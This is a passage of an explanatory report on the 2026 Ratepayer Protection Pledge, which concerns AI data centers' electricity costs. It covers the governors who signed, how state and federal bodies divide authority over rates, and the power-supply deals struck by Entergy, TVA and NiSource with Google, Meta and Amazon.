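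### The governors

Greg Gianforte of Montana was one of the first governors to sign. He had done so by 8 July, more than two weeks before Trump's event, according to Montana Governor's Office's *Gov. Gianforte Signs Ratepayer Protection Pledge to Protect Montana Consumers* (2026). The White House's July document names 23 governors, all Republicans:

- **South:** Kay Ivey (Alabama), Sarah Sanders (Arkansas), Brian Kemp (Georgia), Jeff Landry (Louisiana), Tate Reeves (Mississippi), Kevin Stitt (Oklahoma), Henry McMaster (South Carolina), Bill Lee (Tennessee), Greg Abbott (Texas) and Patrick Morrisey (West Virginia).
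- **Midwest:** Mike Braun (Indiana), Kim Reynolds (Iowa), Mike Kehoe (Missouri), Jim Pillen (Nebraska), Kelly Armstrong (North Dakota), Mike DeWine (Ohio) and Larry Rhoden (South Dakota).
- **West:** Mike Dunleavy (Alaska), Brad Little (Idaho), Greg Gianforte (Montana), Joe Lombardo (Nevada), Spencer Cox (Utah) and Mark Gordon (Wyoming).

The EPA said the expansion also included state legislators. The July document does not name any, and the White House's web page has no category for them.

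Three of the 26 Republican governors did not sign: Ron DeSantis of Florida, Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire and Phil Scott of Vermont. States Newsroom reported that they had "declined," while Straight Arrow News' *Trump expanding pledge to keep AI data centers from costing Americans more* said only that they had not signed. Neither outlet gave a reason.

DeSantis seems to share the pledge's aim. In May, he signed a state law that he said would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs to households and small businesses, AP reported. Scott vetoed a data center bill the same month. In his veto letter, published in VermontBiz's *Scott vetoes data center bill H.727* (2026), he argued that Vermont already had rules to address its concerns and could not risk driving jobs and investment to other states. Both decisions came before the July expansion, so they are at most weak evidence of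 why the two men did not sign.

No Democratic governor signed, but the White House may not have asked any of them. Spokespeople for Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Wes Moore of Maryland told NOTUS that the White House had not invited either governor. Guillén also reported that Democratic governors had heard nothing from it. The all-Republican list is therefore weak evidence that Democrats oppose making data centers pay. Shapiro and Moore had taken part in the administration's January agreement on PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C.

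All 13 governors in the PJM region signed the January statement of principles, according to a White House spokeswoman quoted by AP. Only four of them, the governors of Indiana, Ohio, Tennessee and West Virginia, signed the pledge. The other nine include the governor of Virginia, the state with the most data centers.

Many households in the other nine states still have a utility that signed. For example, Exelon serves parts of Illinois, Maryland and Pennsylvania, and Public Service Enterprise Group serves much of New Jersey. But many governors can appoint state regulators and sign bills into law, which a utility cannot do. The governors who did not sign have made no promise under the pledge to use those powers.

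## Who sets electricity rates and what a signature can change

Neither the president nor any governor sets household electricity rates. In the Federal Power Act of 1935, Congress divided authority over rates between the federal government and the states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states and wholesale sales, in which one company sells power to another for resale. The states regulate local distribution and retail sales, which are sales to whoever uses the power. A data center is normally a retail customer, however much electricity it uses, so the state mainly determines what it pays.

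Federal decisions still affect household bills. Once FERC has approved a wholesale price, a state commission generally has to let the utility recover it from customers. The commission can ask whether the utility should have bought cheaper power elsewhere, but it cannot rule that the price itself was too high. The commission can also decide how much of the cost each class of customers pays. Most of Texas has its own grid, largely outside FERC's authority, so the state regulates wholesale power there as well.

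FERC's chair, Laura Swett, has said that the agency will use its full authority to build the grid that data centers need, according to *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, a Brookings Institution commentary (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026). But when FERC told grid operators in June 2026 to defend or revise their rules for large customers, it left the states to prevent cost shifts among retail customers, Latitude Media reported.

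The White House has even less say over retail rates. On the day of the March signing, administration officials acknowledged that states and their regulators would have to enforce the pledge, Nilsen reported. Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard Law School, told CNN that the White House had "the bully pulpit but no legal authority" to make data centers pay their full costs. The state regulators' national association, NARUC (2026), said the day after the signing that it appreciated the recognition that states and their commissions are responsible for designing rates that prevent cost shifts.

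### What a state commission can approve

About three-quarters of Americans get their power from shareholder-owned utilities, according to Anya Draves of the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center. These utilities need a state commission's approval for their rates, which must be "just and reasonable." In 1944, the US Supreme Court described this standard as balancing the interests of investors and consumers. A rate has to give a well-run utility a fair chance to cover its costs and attract capital, but customers should not have to pay for waste or excessive profit.

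A utility also may not discriminate unduly between customers. It can charge two groups different prices if they cost different amounts to serve or carry different risks, but it can't charge data centers more just because they are unpopular. To get a separate data center rate approved, it needs evidence of different costs or risks, such as the price of new equipment or the chance that a customer will leave early.

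The free-market R Street Institute thinks the pledge conflicts with this principle. Its staff argue in *State utility laws are the primary barrier* that customers can normally contract with new or existing power plants, whereas the pledge limits data centers to new ones. The conflict seems minor while companies accept the limit voluntarily, but it would be more serious if a commission imposed the limit on a data center whose owner had not signed.

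The institute's larger complaint is about state laws that give one utility the exclusive right to sell electricity in an area. A data center there can't buy from another supplier without the utility's cooperation or a change in the law, even if both companies have signed the pledge. The institute would want more states to let businesses choose their supplier even without the pledge, but its description of the legal obstacle is accurate.

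Once a commission has approved a rate, the utility has to charge it. Duke Energy signed the pledge in July, but it still has to get a new rate approved before it can charge data centers more or households less.

### How three signers would change a rate

The steps depend on who owns the utility. The table compares Duke, a typical cooperative and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA).

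| | Duke Energy | Typical cooperative | TVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the rate | Company staff, who file it with the commission along with a cost study | Cooperative staff or a consultant | TVA staff |
| What happens next | Other parties file testimony, and the commission holds a hearing | The board reviews the costs and notifies members | The board publishes an agenda and hears public comments |
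| Who decides | State commission, by written order | Board elected by the members, by vote | Board appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, by vote |
| Who can reverse the decision | State courts, on appeal | Members, by electing a new board | The president, by replacing directors, or Congress, by changing the law |

Duke has electric utilities in North Carolina, South Carolina, Florida, Indiana, Ohio and Kentucky. A company-wide change would therefore need approval from six commissions, each with its own rules and its own view of the costs. Consumer advocates, manufacturers and data center companies can contest the proposal. Of the six governors, only those of South Carolina, Indiana and Ohio signed the pledge.

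Getting a new rate approved can take more than a year. AEP Ohio began seeking a special rate for data centers in May 2024, Peskoe said in the Salata Institute interview *The data center boom is colliding with the grid's hardest problems* (2026). Ohio's commission approved the rate in July 2025.

Even so, Duke's signature could matter, because utilities usually write the first draft of new rates. Peskoe said that they "hold the pen," while data centers are only customers. The Regulatory Assistance Project, a nonprofit that advises regulators, found that commission proceedings on data centers often began with a utility's proposal. A commission can open a case itself, but it depends on the utility for much of the cost data. A utility that took the pledge seriously could therefore speed up the process considerably, while one that did not could file a weak proposal and leave others to find the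 gaps.

A cooperative can move much faster because its board can often commission a cost study, propose a rate and adopt it within a few months, without a state regulator's approval. About two-thirds of the utilities that joined in July were cooperatives, and many of them could adopt a data center rate on their own authority, with or without the pledge.

Their independence has limits:

- Some states regulate cooperatives' rates. In Kentucky, the state commission oversees Big Rivers Electric Corporation, so the cooperative can't carry out its promise to protect its members by a board vote alone.
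- A local board controls its own charges, but it has only one voice among several in setting the price of power from the larger cooperative that supplies it, which is usually its biggest expense.
- Members can vote out a board that gets a data center deal wrong, but turnout in these elections is often low, and the contract may outlast the directors who signed it.

Signing was also far from universal among cooperatives. Nine of Oklahoma's 30 local cooperatives joined, Pierce reported.

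City-owned utilities and public power districts work much the same way. The Colorado Springs city council serves as the utility's board, and voters in the Omaha area elect the directors of their power district. Many publicly owned utilities have adopted or are developing special terms for large new customers, according to the American Public Power Association.

### TVA's new rate for data centers

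TVA is the only one of the three whose rates are set by people the president chooses. It sells most of its power to local utilities, which pass the wholesale cost on to households. No state commission approves its rates.

TVA's board created a separate rate for data centers on 20 August 2026, four weeks after TVA announced that it had signed the pledge. TVA (2026) said the rate would protect consumers and keep energy affordable as demand rose. The rate took effect on 1 October for new and existing data centers, with a three-year phase-in, according to 256 Today's *TVA board approves higher power rates for data centers*. TVA's chief financial officer, Tom Rice, told directors he expected data centers' bills to rise by about 10% on average.

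The change is substantial, and in one respect it goes further than the pledge, which covers only companies' "new energy demands." But a 10% increase alone does not show that data centers now pay their full cost, because that depends on how far short their old rate fell.

TVA had started work on the new rate well before the pledge existed, although the American Public Power Association described the vote as reaffirming the commitment TVA made by signing. In early 2025, Trump fired several directors whom President Biden had appointed, according to Knox News' *TVA could raise data centers' rates*. The firings left the board without a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to create a rate class or change base rates, and TVA shelved the plan.

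At a hearing on new nominees that October, the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2025) heard that TVA also needed a quorum to approve large customers' applications for power. The Senate confirmed four directors in December. By February 2026, a month before the pledge, TVA was promising to work with the restored board to keep data centers from raising other customers' rates, according to Axios' *TVA pledges to tackle "electric rate fairness" as data center demand surges* (2026). Data centers made up 18% of TVA's industrial demand in 2025.

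The dates suggest that the missing quorum was the main obstacle, though the signature may have added some urgency. The president had helped to delay the kind of rate his pledge now promotes. The procedure was simple once the board could act. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) listed the rate change as one agenda item for a two-hour public session, alongside the annual budget and TVA's long-term energy plan.

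### What governors can do

In most states, the governor appoints utility commissioners, often with state senate approval. A governor who wants data centers to pay more can choose people who agree. But commissioners usually serve fixed, staggered terms and have to decide each case on the evidence, so the governor generally can't replace them all at once or order a particular result.

Many of the 23 governors who signed lack even this power. Voters elect commissioners in about ten states, including Georgia, Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma. In South Carolina, the legislature elects them. Nebraska's electricity comes from public power districts, cooperatives and city utilities, whose own boards set the rates. In Tennessee, TVA and the local utilities it supplies serve nearly everyone, so Governor Bill Lee has little formal control over rates.

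Greg Abbott of Texas is in a stronger position because he appoints the state's utility commissioners. He told the commission and the state's grid operator to protect customers from the cost of data center projects as far as they could, according to Law360's *Abbott Wants Ratepayer Protections From Data Center Costs*. Such an instruction can make the issue a top priority for the commission, but the commission still has to write the rules.

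Governors can also comment on a rate case. Spencer Cox of Utah made pointed remarks during a long dispute over a rate increase at Rocky Mountain Power and later changed his tone, according to the Daily Herald's *As Utah approves settlement with Rocky Mountain Power, advocates worry about transparency* (2026). The dispute reached the state supreme court before the Utah commission approved a settlement. Cox and the utility's parent company, Berkshire Hathaway Energy, had both signed the pledge, but the commission made the decision.

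A dispute in Louisiana bears more directly on data centers. Governor Jeff Landry, the utility Entergy and Meta have all signed the pledge. Entergy Louisiana says its agreements to supply Meta's data center in Richland Parish will save customers nearly $3 billion over 20 years. Entergy also wants to buy an aging gas plant in Texas. A consultant to the Louisiana Public Service Commission concluded that the plant would mainly serve Meta and raise other customers' rates, according to Latitude Media. Entergy and Meta deny this and say the plant would meet general growth in demand.

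Landry and other state officials have raised concerns about the purchase, and the elected commission will decide whether to allow it. The pledge doesn't settle whether this plant counts as Meta's own power, so people who agree that Meta should pay for its own power could still disagree about the purchase. Environmental and consumer groups had already asked the commission in January to investigate the Meta project's financial structure, according to Biz New Orleans' *CEBA Points to Tech Investment Behind Ratepayer Pledge*.

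Governors can also propose and sign bills, and some have already used state laws to deal with data center costs. They can press utilities directly without signing the pledge. In April, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania wrote to utility leaders about their "excessive rate requests," noting that 13 utilities had asked for $975 million in higher rates in 2025 after earning $1.4 billion in profits the year before (Shapiro, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul of New York went further and signed an order banning the construction of large data centers for a year, Boak and Daly reported.

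Many governors also want data centers for the jobs and tax revenue. Draves warns that a state with stricter rules risks losing projects to its neighbors. That risk would be smaller if all the governors who signed adopted similar protections, which is a reasonable argument for a common pledge. But the July addendum doesn't commit them to a common rule, so each still has a reason to offer better terms than other states.

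### How far the July signatures answer the critics

In March, Peskoe said Trump had provided "an unenforceable corporate commitment that has no details," according to Biz New Orleans. Lena Moffitt of Evergreen Action called the March signing a "photo op," Newsday reported, and used the same phrase about the expansion in July. According to Guillén, other critics thought the administration wanted to distract voters from fuel prices, which had soared because of the Iran war.

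Whether the signers can deliver matters more than the administration's motives. The companies that signed in March do not set electricity rates and can withdraw at any time, according to Inside Climate News' *Big Tech Signs Trump Pledge to Pay Data-Center Power Costs*. Amanda Garcia, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, told the outlet that even a pledge with enforcement terms would be impractical because hundreds of state and local officials make the relevant decisions.

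Matthew Freedman, a lawyer at the California consumer group The Utility Reform Network, told Boak and Daly that companies that had signed the pledge were opposing state efforts to make them deliver on it. A company might have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, for example if the bill made it pay for costs it did not cause. But the pledge commits companies to negotiate separate rates with state governments, so it is fair to ask what rules they would accept instead.

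On its pledge page, the White House notes that skeptics, including *The Wall Street Journal*, doubted that anyone could enforce the pledge, because state regulators and the buyers and sellers of electricity set power prices. Its main reply is that it now has commitments "from every one of them."

Electricity buyers and sellers have signed the pledge, but the published list does not include any state utility commissions. The White House seems to be counting governors as regulators, although many governors don't choose their state's commissioners, and 27 governors have not signed.

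Jeff Dennis made a more modest argument to NOTUS, that the new signers could make a difference at the institutions able to enforce the pledge. This is persuasive for cooperatives and publicly owned utilities, whose boards can often adopt the necessary rates themselves. It is partly persuasive for companies like Duke, which write the proposals that commissions consider. The pledge's signers in March included customers who promised to accept different rates, and since July they have also included utilities that can propose those rates.

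But utilities' financial incentives have not changed. Peskoe told Inside Climate News that utilities were not charging data centers the full cost of grid upgrades because they wanted to attract the centers and profit from the boom. Shareholder-owned utilities also earn a return on what they build for a data center, even when households pay part of the bill. By late July, utilities had asked state regulators for $18.6 billion in rate increases in 2026, according to Latitude Media. Much of that has nothing to do with data centers, but the requests show that a utility can sign the pledge and still ask households for more money.

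Klaus and MacCarthy take a more favorable view of the pledge. Writing two weeks before the expansion, they called the combination of the pledge and separate state rates a "viable framework." They argue that it addresses the two main risks to households: paying for a data center's power and paying for equipment the data center no longer needs. They also think the companies' support makes it politically safer for officials to impose protections. Brookings discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among its donors and says donations did not influence the findings.

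Their view is closer to Peskoe's than it first appears. They write that only parts of the pledge have become law or regulation, in only some states, and that legislatures, commissions and governors have to turn the rest into detailed rules. They suggest that NARUC or an independent body draft a model rate for commissions to adapt. Peskoe told CNN it was noteworthy that the White House and the companies had conceded that large data centers can raise everyone's bills. That concession could be useful in a state where a utility still denies that they can.

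Peskoe's criticism about missing details still applies after July because the commitments did not change. The details exist only in the large-load tariffs that utilities and commissions have adopted separately. The criticism about enforcement also still applies, because the new signatures did not create a penalty or give households the right to complain.

State action cannot fully protect households that buy power from a regional market. Abe Silverman, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Latitude Media that he expected any solution to come from bold state leaders, but that no state could entirely shield itself from higher market costs. FERC and the grid operators would have to address those costs, and none of them has signed the pledge.

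### Whether anyone could use the pledge against a signer

The law firm Perkins Coie concluded that the main ways of enforcing the pledge are "reputational and political." But its *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* also told companies that had not signed to expect regulators to use the pledge as a benchmark when dividing costs. If regulators do, the pledge would presumably carry at least as much weight against companies that signed it.

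If a technology company objects at a commission hearing to paying for capacity it has reserved but does not use, a consumer advocate could quote the company's promise to pay "whether they use the electricity or not" and ask its witness to explain the change in position. This is probably the most useful sentence in the pledge for an advocate, because it has few qualifiers. The promise on network upgrades would be less useful, because it is qualified by the word "adequate."

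The pledge would be weaker evidence against a utility. If Duke signed the same addendum as the governors, it promised only to implement the principles as far as its position allowed. In either case, the commission could not set a rate based on the pledge alone and would still need evidence of what it costs to serve the data center.

A household that sued for breach of the pledge would have a harder case. Courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract, which is called promissory estoppel. In New York, the person suing has to show a clear and unambiguous promise, reasonable reliance on it and an injury caused by that reliance, according to Commercial Division Blog's *Promissory Estoppel Claim Dismissed for Failure Adequately to Allege a Promise* (2020). The pledge's vague wording makes a clear promise hard to prove. Reliance may be even harder to prove, because most households would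 have bought electricity from the same utility anyway. A town that approved a data center after the owner cited the pledge might have a better claim.

Under the filed-rate doctrine, customers also generally can't recover damages from a utility for charging a rate that a regulator approved, because awarding them would amount to a court setting a different rate. Customers usually have to challenge the rate before the commission or appeal its order instead.

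Consumer protection law could apply if a signer misled the public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, and its *Advertising Retail Electricity and Natural Gas* explains how advertising rules apply to energy sellers. A utility would take a legal risk if it advertised that data centers had not raised its customers' bills when its own figures showed they had. Breaking a broad promise about the future is different, because the company may not have lied when it made the promise. Many state consumer laws also exempt conduct that a regulator has approved.

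Other voluntary corporate promises have given the public little legal protection. *Making Corporate Commitments Count* (Saad, 2020) found that consumers and investors had almost no legal way to hold companies to their public commitments on racial justice. The retailer Target, for example, dropped its diversity initiatives and cited a changing "external landscape," according to a review of Caley Petrucci's article *Corporate Goodwill* (2026) on the legal site Jotwell.

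A signed service contract is much harder to abandon than the pledge. If a data center agrees to pay for a substation over 15 years and the commission approves the contract, the utility can demand the money even if the company withdraws from the pledge. Peskoe told the Salata Institute that nothing becomes real until utilities sign contracts, file them and get regulators' approval.

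## Supplying new power for data centers

In the pledge's first commitment, companies promise to "build, bring, or buy" new power and to pay its full cost. They can do this in four main ways, which leave the risks with different people:

| Arrangement | Who owns the plant | Who bears fuel risk | Who bears overruns | How costs can still reach households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant on the data center's site | The data center company or a specialist supplier | The data center company | The owner or its builder | The site needs the grid for backup, or its fuel use raises gas prices |
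| Contract with an independent plant | A developer | Depends on the contract | Usually the developer | The plant is late or not running, and the data center uses other supply |
| Utility plant under a special contract | The utility | Often all customers, through fuel charges | The data center as far as its contract provides, then other customers or shareholders | The contract leaves out some costs or ends before the plant is paid off |
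| Separate generating company | A sister company of the utility | The data center, in the Indiana case below | The data center and shareholders | Losses raise the utility's borrowing costs |

### What makes supply additional

The pledge calls for "new or otherwise additive power plants" because buying from an existing plant only changes who gets its output. Suppose a region's plants can supply 10,000 MW, its customers need 9,500 MW at the busiest hour, and a new data center needs 600 MW. If the data center contracts with an existing 600 MW plant, the other customers have 9,400 MW left and must find another 100 MW, even if the data center's owner pays the plant's full cost. If the owner pays for a new 600 MW plant instead, the other customers keep the 10,000 MW they had.

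An existing plant can count as additional if it would otherwise have closed. Google is helping to restart a nuclear plant in Iowa, according to *A Pledge for Power*, a statement from CEBA, an association of companies that buy clean energy. A new plant adds nothing if its developer would have built it anyway. CEBA counts more than 127 gigawatts (GW, each 1,000 MW) of clean energy deals since 2014, of which at least 65.6 GW was operating by March 2026, but the total does not show how many of the plants depended on the deals.

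A utility can also build new plants and still end up with less total capacity. Arkansas Advanced Energy's *Statement on Entergy Arkansas's $1.6B Double Dip* points out that the utility is retiring about 2,325 MW of old plants while adding about 1,200 MW from two new gas plants. If the old plants would have closed even without data centers, the new ones still count as added supply. But customers have less spare supply than announcements of new plants suggest.

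It also matters when a plant runs, because a solar farm can produce as much energy over a year as a data center uses and still supply nothing on a winter evening. NIPSCO, a utility in northern Indiana, is planning 3,000 MW of gas plants and batteries for Amazon. Its witness estimated that replacing them with wind, solar and batteries would take 7,464 MW, according to the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *Order of the Commission* (2026). NIPSCO was arguing against a proposal to use more renewable energy, but it based the estimate on the regional grid operator's method for rating plants.

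### Building a plant on site

Crusoe's 900 MW campus in Abilene, Texas, is the only example of self-supply among the seven that the White House listed in July; the other six are arrangements with utilities. If the campus runs entirely on its own gas plant and batteries, as the White House says, no utility has to build anything for it. Crusoe and its investors bear the construction risk, and Crusoe or its tenants pay for the gas. A plant that sells nothing to the public has no rates for a state commission to approve, so outsiders can't use a rate case to check the White House's claim.

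A plant like this could still affect households, mainly through its need for backup. If a campus relies on the grid when its turbines fail, the grid needs hundreds of megawatts ready at short notice, and someone has to pay for that capacity even if the campus rarely uses it. A campus with no grid connection avoids this problem but needs its own spare generators.

On-site plants also compete with other users for gas. A 900 MW plant with typical efficiency, averaging 80% of capacity, would burn roughly 0.13 billion cubic feet a day, or about 0.15% of US consumption. One campus would barely affect gas prices, but dozens could raise them, and households would then pay more for heating and for electricity from gas plants.

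### Buying from an independent plant

Conkling and Scott (2026) announced in *Our largest solar and battery storage project ever* that Google would invest in the Steel River Energy Center, a solar and battery project in Mississippi County, Arkansas, and buy energy and storage from it. The first two phases will have 1.6 GW of solar panels and 1.9 GWh of batteries. The developer, Cypress Creek Energy, plans to complete a third phase by 2029, according to Power Online's *Cypress Creek And Google Break Ground On America's Largest Solar Project* (2026).

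In a contract like this, the developer usually bears construction overruns because it has agreed on a price in advance. If costs rise too far, it may ask for a higher price or abandon the project. Solar has no fuel cost, but with a gas plant the buyer often agrees to pay whatever the fuel costs.

Steel River's power will flow into the grid through the utility Entergy Arkansas, not directly to Google's buildings, according to Benchmark Minerals' *Google to purchase 100% of output from the US’s largest under-construction BESS* (a BESS is a battery energy storage system). Google's data center in West Memphis will still be Entergy's customer, and Entergy will have to supply it after dark. The 1.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries could run a 600 MW data center for just over three hours. Steel River can therefore add to supply without replacing all the plants that Google needs, and other customers depend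 on Google's electricity rate to cover its share of the cost of the remaining plants.

### Paying a utility to build: Google in Arkansas

Entergy Arkansas is also building Arkansas Cypress Solar, largely to serve the West Memphis data center. The plant is separate from the Steel River project and will have 600 MW of solar panels and 350 MW of batteries, at a cost of about $1.6 billion. Entergy will own it and use its power for all customers. According to Entergy Arkansas' *Generating Arkansas Jobs Act facts*, Google will cover the plant's full cost over a 20-year contract.

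Households started paying toward Cypress before Google. A 2025 state law lets utilities charge customers for the financing costs of plants under construction. Entergy says this charge is $5.77 a month for a household using 1,000 kWh, including $1.76 for Cypress. The charge first appeared on bills in June 2026, and Google's service is due to start in February 2027. At the current rate, that household would pay about $14 toward Cypress before then.

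That is a small sum, but farmers with electric irrigation pumps pay far more. Walsh (2026), in *Hickey apologizes for vote on utility law*, reports that Don Kittler, a farmer in Carlisle, told legislators the charge added $12,760 to his August bills. Most of the charge pays for two new gas plants rather than Cypress. If Cypress accounts for the same share of Kittler's charge as of a household's, he paid about $3,900 for it.

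Entergy kept the details of Google's contract confidential until the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette published some of them on 31 August 2026. A resident, Jessica Kivell, had obtained the records from the state commission and shared them with the newspaper. Google would pay $526 million toward Cypress, about a third of the construction cost, plus $190 million for transmission upgrades, according to Axios' *Google will pay $716M for data center power* (2026). The $526 million consisted of $443 million in accelerated payments and $83 million in minimum payments for reserved capacity. Entergy sued over the publication but dropped the case in September, according to DeMillo's *Entergy Arkansas drops lawsuit over newspaper’s publication of data center agreement details* (2026).

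Entergy Arkansas responded that the newspaper had made a "careless mathematical error" by counting only one year of the minimum payments. Google would pay at least $83 million every year for 20 years, so the total would be:

$443 million + (20 × $83 million) = $2.103 billion

The size of the minimum payment supports Entergy's reading. For a 600 MW customer, $83 million a year is about $11.50 per kilowatt per month, a normal price for reserved capacity. Spread over 20 years, the same sum would be only 58 cents per kilowatt per month. Danni Hoefer, the state commission's chief of staff, still gave the total as $526 million at a legislative hearing on 19 October.

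Even if Entergy is right, $2.1 billion in payments over 20 years may not cover a plant that costs $1.6 billion today, because Entergy has to finance the plant while it waits for the money. If Google paid the $443 million at the start, and the later payments are discounted at 7% a year, the $2.1 billion would be worth about $1.3 billion today. The two totals are therefore not directly comparable. This calculation does not establish a shortfall, since Google may well pay more than the minimum and tax credits may lower the plant's cost.

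Entergy's use of the figure $2.1 billion is also confusing. The company told the newspaper that Google would pay $2.1 billion and that the net benefit to Arkansas customers would be $1.1 billion. But its fact page says that the agreement will deliver "$2.1 billion in customer savings." Google's payments are not the same as customer savings, because Entergy has to spend much of the money on serving Google. The matching figures could be a coincidence, but Entergy does not explain the savings figure.

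Another problem raised at the October hearing was how Entergy and Google agreed to treat the $526 million. They count it as payment for electric service, which lowers all customers' rates gradually over the plant's life. If they had instead subtracted it from the plant's cost at the start, customers would have owed Entergy a return on about $1.1 billion instead of $1.6 billion. At a 7% return, that would save customers about $37 million in the first year.

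The commission's staff estimated that subtracting the money would have saved customers about $308 million in 2025 dollars, Walsh reported. Households bear about 39% of these costs, so their share of the savings would be about $120 million. Entergy's John Bethel disputed the estimate. He said the contract requires Google to cover the plant's full cost, so a cheaper plant would lower Google's payments rather than other customers' bills.

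Hoefer also said that the staff had tested the contract in 14 scenarios and that none shifted costs to other customers. That result and the $308 million estimate could both be right, because a contract can leave households no worse off than they would be without Google and still give them less than another contract would have. Whether households or Google would have received the $308 million depends on the contract's terms, most of which remain secret.

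Entergy collects money for Cypress from both its customers and Google, which Arkansas Advanced Energy calls a "double dip." The criticism goes too far if Entergy uses Google's payments to lower customers' rates, as it says it will. But Entergy earns a return on the full $1.6 billion, so it has a reason to prefer this arrangement.

### Deciding which plants are for Meta in Louisiana

Entergy's Louisiana utility has a similar arrangement with Meta, but the parties disagree about which plants Meta should pay for. The state commission approved three new gas plants in August 2025 to supply Meta's data center in Richland Parish. *Entergy sees progress on Arkansas data center deal, strong Q3 sales* (Martucci, 2026) reports that Entergy has since signed pipeline contracts for enough gas to supply 10 new plants in the state. The White House says Meta pays all the costs "to connect" its data center,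 which is a narrower promise than paying for all the power it uses.

The hardest case is Entergy's plan to buy the aging Texas gas plant. The commission's consultant attributes the purchase to Meta's demand, while the companies attribute it to general growth. Both explanations could be partly true, because a utility runs all its plants as one system and no plant's electricity goes only to Meta.

One way to settle the dispute is to plan the system twice, once with Meta and once without it. If Entergy would not need the Texas plant without Meta, Meta caused the plant's whole cost. If Entergy would need the plant in 2034 anyway but has to buy it in 2028 because of Meta, Meta caused the cost of owning it six years early. The result depends on Entergy's forecast of other customers' demand, so the commission would need to check that forecast independently.

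Buying the existing plant would also add nothing to total supply unless its current owner was about to close it or Entergy expanded it. An aging plant may need expensive repairs, and Entergy can ask all its customers to pay for them if the commission accepts that the plant serves general growth.

### A separate generating company in Indiana

NIPSCO's parent, NiSource, has gone furthest in separating the cost of data centers from other customers' bills. It set up a company, usually called GenCo, to build and own power plants for data centers. NiSource renamed the company NiSource Generation Company in August (NiSource, 2026). GenCo sells power to NIPSCO, which sells it to data centers. S&P Global reported that GenCo has no retail customers and cannot sign a supply contract with NIPSCO until NIPSCO has a contract with a data center or another very large customer.

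Amazon is the first customer, with demand that will start in January 2027 and reach 2,400 MW by the end of 2032. NIPSCO forecasts a slightly lower peak of 2,300 MW for all its other customers in 2028, according to Yussman (2026), writing for the financial data company FactSet. Serving Amazon will require an estimated $7 billion of investment. If NIPSCO built the plants itself in the usual way and Amazon left, NIPSCO's other customers could be paying for a second power system they did not need.

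Under the 15-year contract, which the Indiana commission approved on 17 June 2026, Amazon pays a fixed charge for capacity and a separate charge for energy, so it bears the fuel risk. Amazon and NIPSCO also agreed on a confidential cap on construction spending and on how to share the risk of higher costs. NiSource's shareholders bear any overrun that Amazon does not cover. Amazon's parent company guarantees its payments, but Amazon may make a one-time cut of 1,200 MW to its reserved capacity until 31 March 2029, Utility Dive reported.

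The claimed $1.4 billion return to customers comes from payments for using NIPSCO's existing grid. NIPSCO will pass these payments on to its other customers as bill credits. The commission's order puts Amazon's contribution at about $1.1 billion over 15 years. The White House attributes the $1.4 billion to agreements with Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, so the remaining $300 million or so presumably comes from Alphabet.

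Once Amazon reaches full demand, a household should receive a credit of about $7 a month, or $82 a year. The actual amount will vary with Amazon's electricity use. The credit is modest compared with recent bill increases. A witness for Citizens Action Coalition, a consumer group, testified that the bill for a NIPSCO household using 1,000 kWh a month had risen 49% in two years.

The coalition's witness, Benjamin Inskeep, argued that Amazon should pay much more for the existing grid. He estimated that other customers would receive $3 billion to $3.5 billion if Amazon paid the same transmission rate as NIPSCO's large industrial customers. NIPSCO called the comparison unfair because Amazon is also paying for about $7 billion of new plants and lines. Industrial customers share the cost of the whole system and don't pay separately for plants of their own.

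The commission sided with NIPSCO. Under its long-standing test, a special contract must cover the added cost of serving the customer and make "some contribution" to the utility's fixed costs. Amazon's contract meets that test, which is easy to pass. The commission also found no evidence that Amazon would have agreed to pay more or come to NIPSCO's territory without this deal. That finding is reasonable, although Amazon had little reason to reveal the most it would pay.

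GenCo does not remove every risk to households. Michael Gorman, a witness for NIPSCO's industrial customers, said that if GenCo defaulted, NIPSCO would still have to serve Amazon and might buy so much power on the market that prices rose for everyone. He said NiSource might also have to rescue GenCo, and a weaker credit rating could make borrowing more expensive for NIPSCO. If a utility has $8 billion invested in its system, a half-percentage-point rise in its cost of capital would add $40 million a year to what its customers owe, even if they paid nothing directly for GenCo's plants.

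After Gorman testified, NIPSCO agreed in a settlement that its other customers would not have to pay costs arising from the Amazon deal. The industrial customers and the state's consumer advocate supported the settlement, which gives households strong protection against direct charges, such as the bill for an unfinished gas plant. Higher borrowing costs would be harder to exclude, because someone would have to show how much of the increase GenCo caused.

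### Waiting for turbines and grid connections

Under all four arrangements, a data center may be ready before its power plant. A few manufacturers make most of the world's large gas turbines, and by 2025 new buyers typically had to wait several years. Smaller turbines and engines can arrive sooner, which is one reason companies put them on site, but they often use more fuel per kWh. Clean energy projects also face delays, which CEBA blames mainly on outdated permitting rules.

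A new plant that serves the grid also needs permission to connect. The grid operator first studies whether the existing lines can carry the plant's power, and developers in many regions have waited years for the result. MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and part of the South, created a fast track with a limited number of places. NIPSCO applied for two of them in August 2025, before the Indiana commission had approved GenCo's structure. It said others would have taken the places if it had not applied then.

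Gorman objected that GenCo had gained an advantage over independent developers, who could not use a utility's name to get into the fast track. He also doubted that GenCo would pay NIPSCO enough for the connection rights. GenCo will reimburse NIPSCO for what it spent on the applications, but the right to connect early may be worth far more.

Until GenCo's plants are ready, Amazon will rely partly on an existing plant owned by another company. NIPSCO bought 600 MW of that plant's capacity for the year starting in mid-2027 and assigned part of it to GenCo. Otherwise, the owner would have had to offer the 600 MW in the capacity auction run by PJM, the neighboring grid operator. The purchase therefore moved capacity from one region to another without adding any.

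NIPSCO says the arrangement saves its other customers millions of dollars because Amazon is paying for some of that capacity. But it also says those customers would have needed all 600 MW even without data centers. In that case, they save money only if NIPSCO can replace the part Amazon pays for at a lower price.

The pledge sets no deadline for new supply. A stricter version could let companies increase their demand only as fast as their new plants start running. Some would object that this would slow the growth of AI, an outcome the administration also wants to avoid.

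### Whether data centers should be free to choose their supplier

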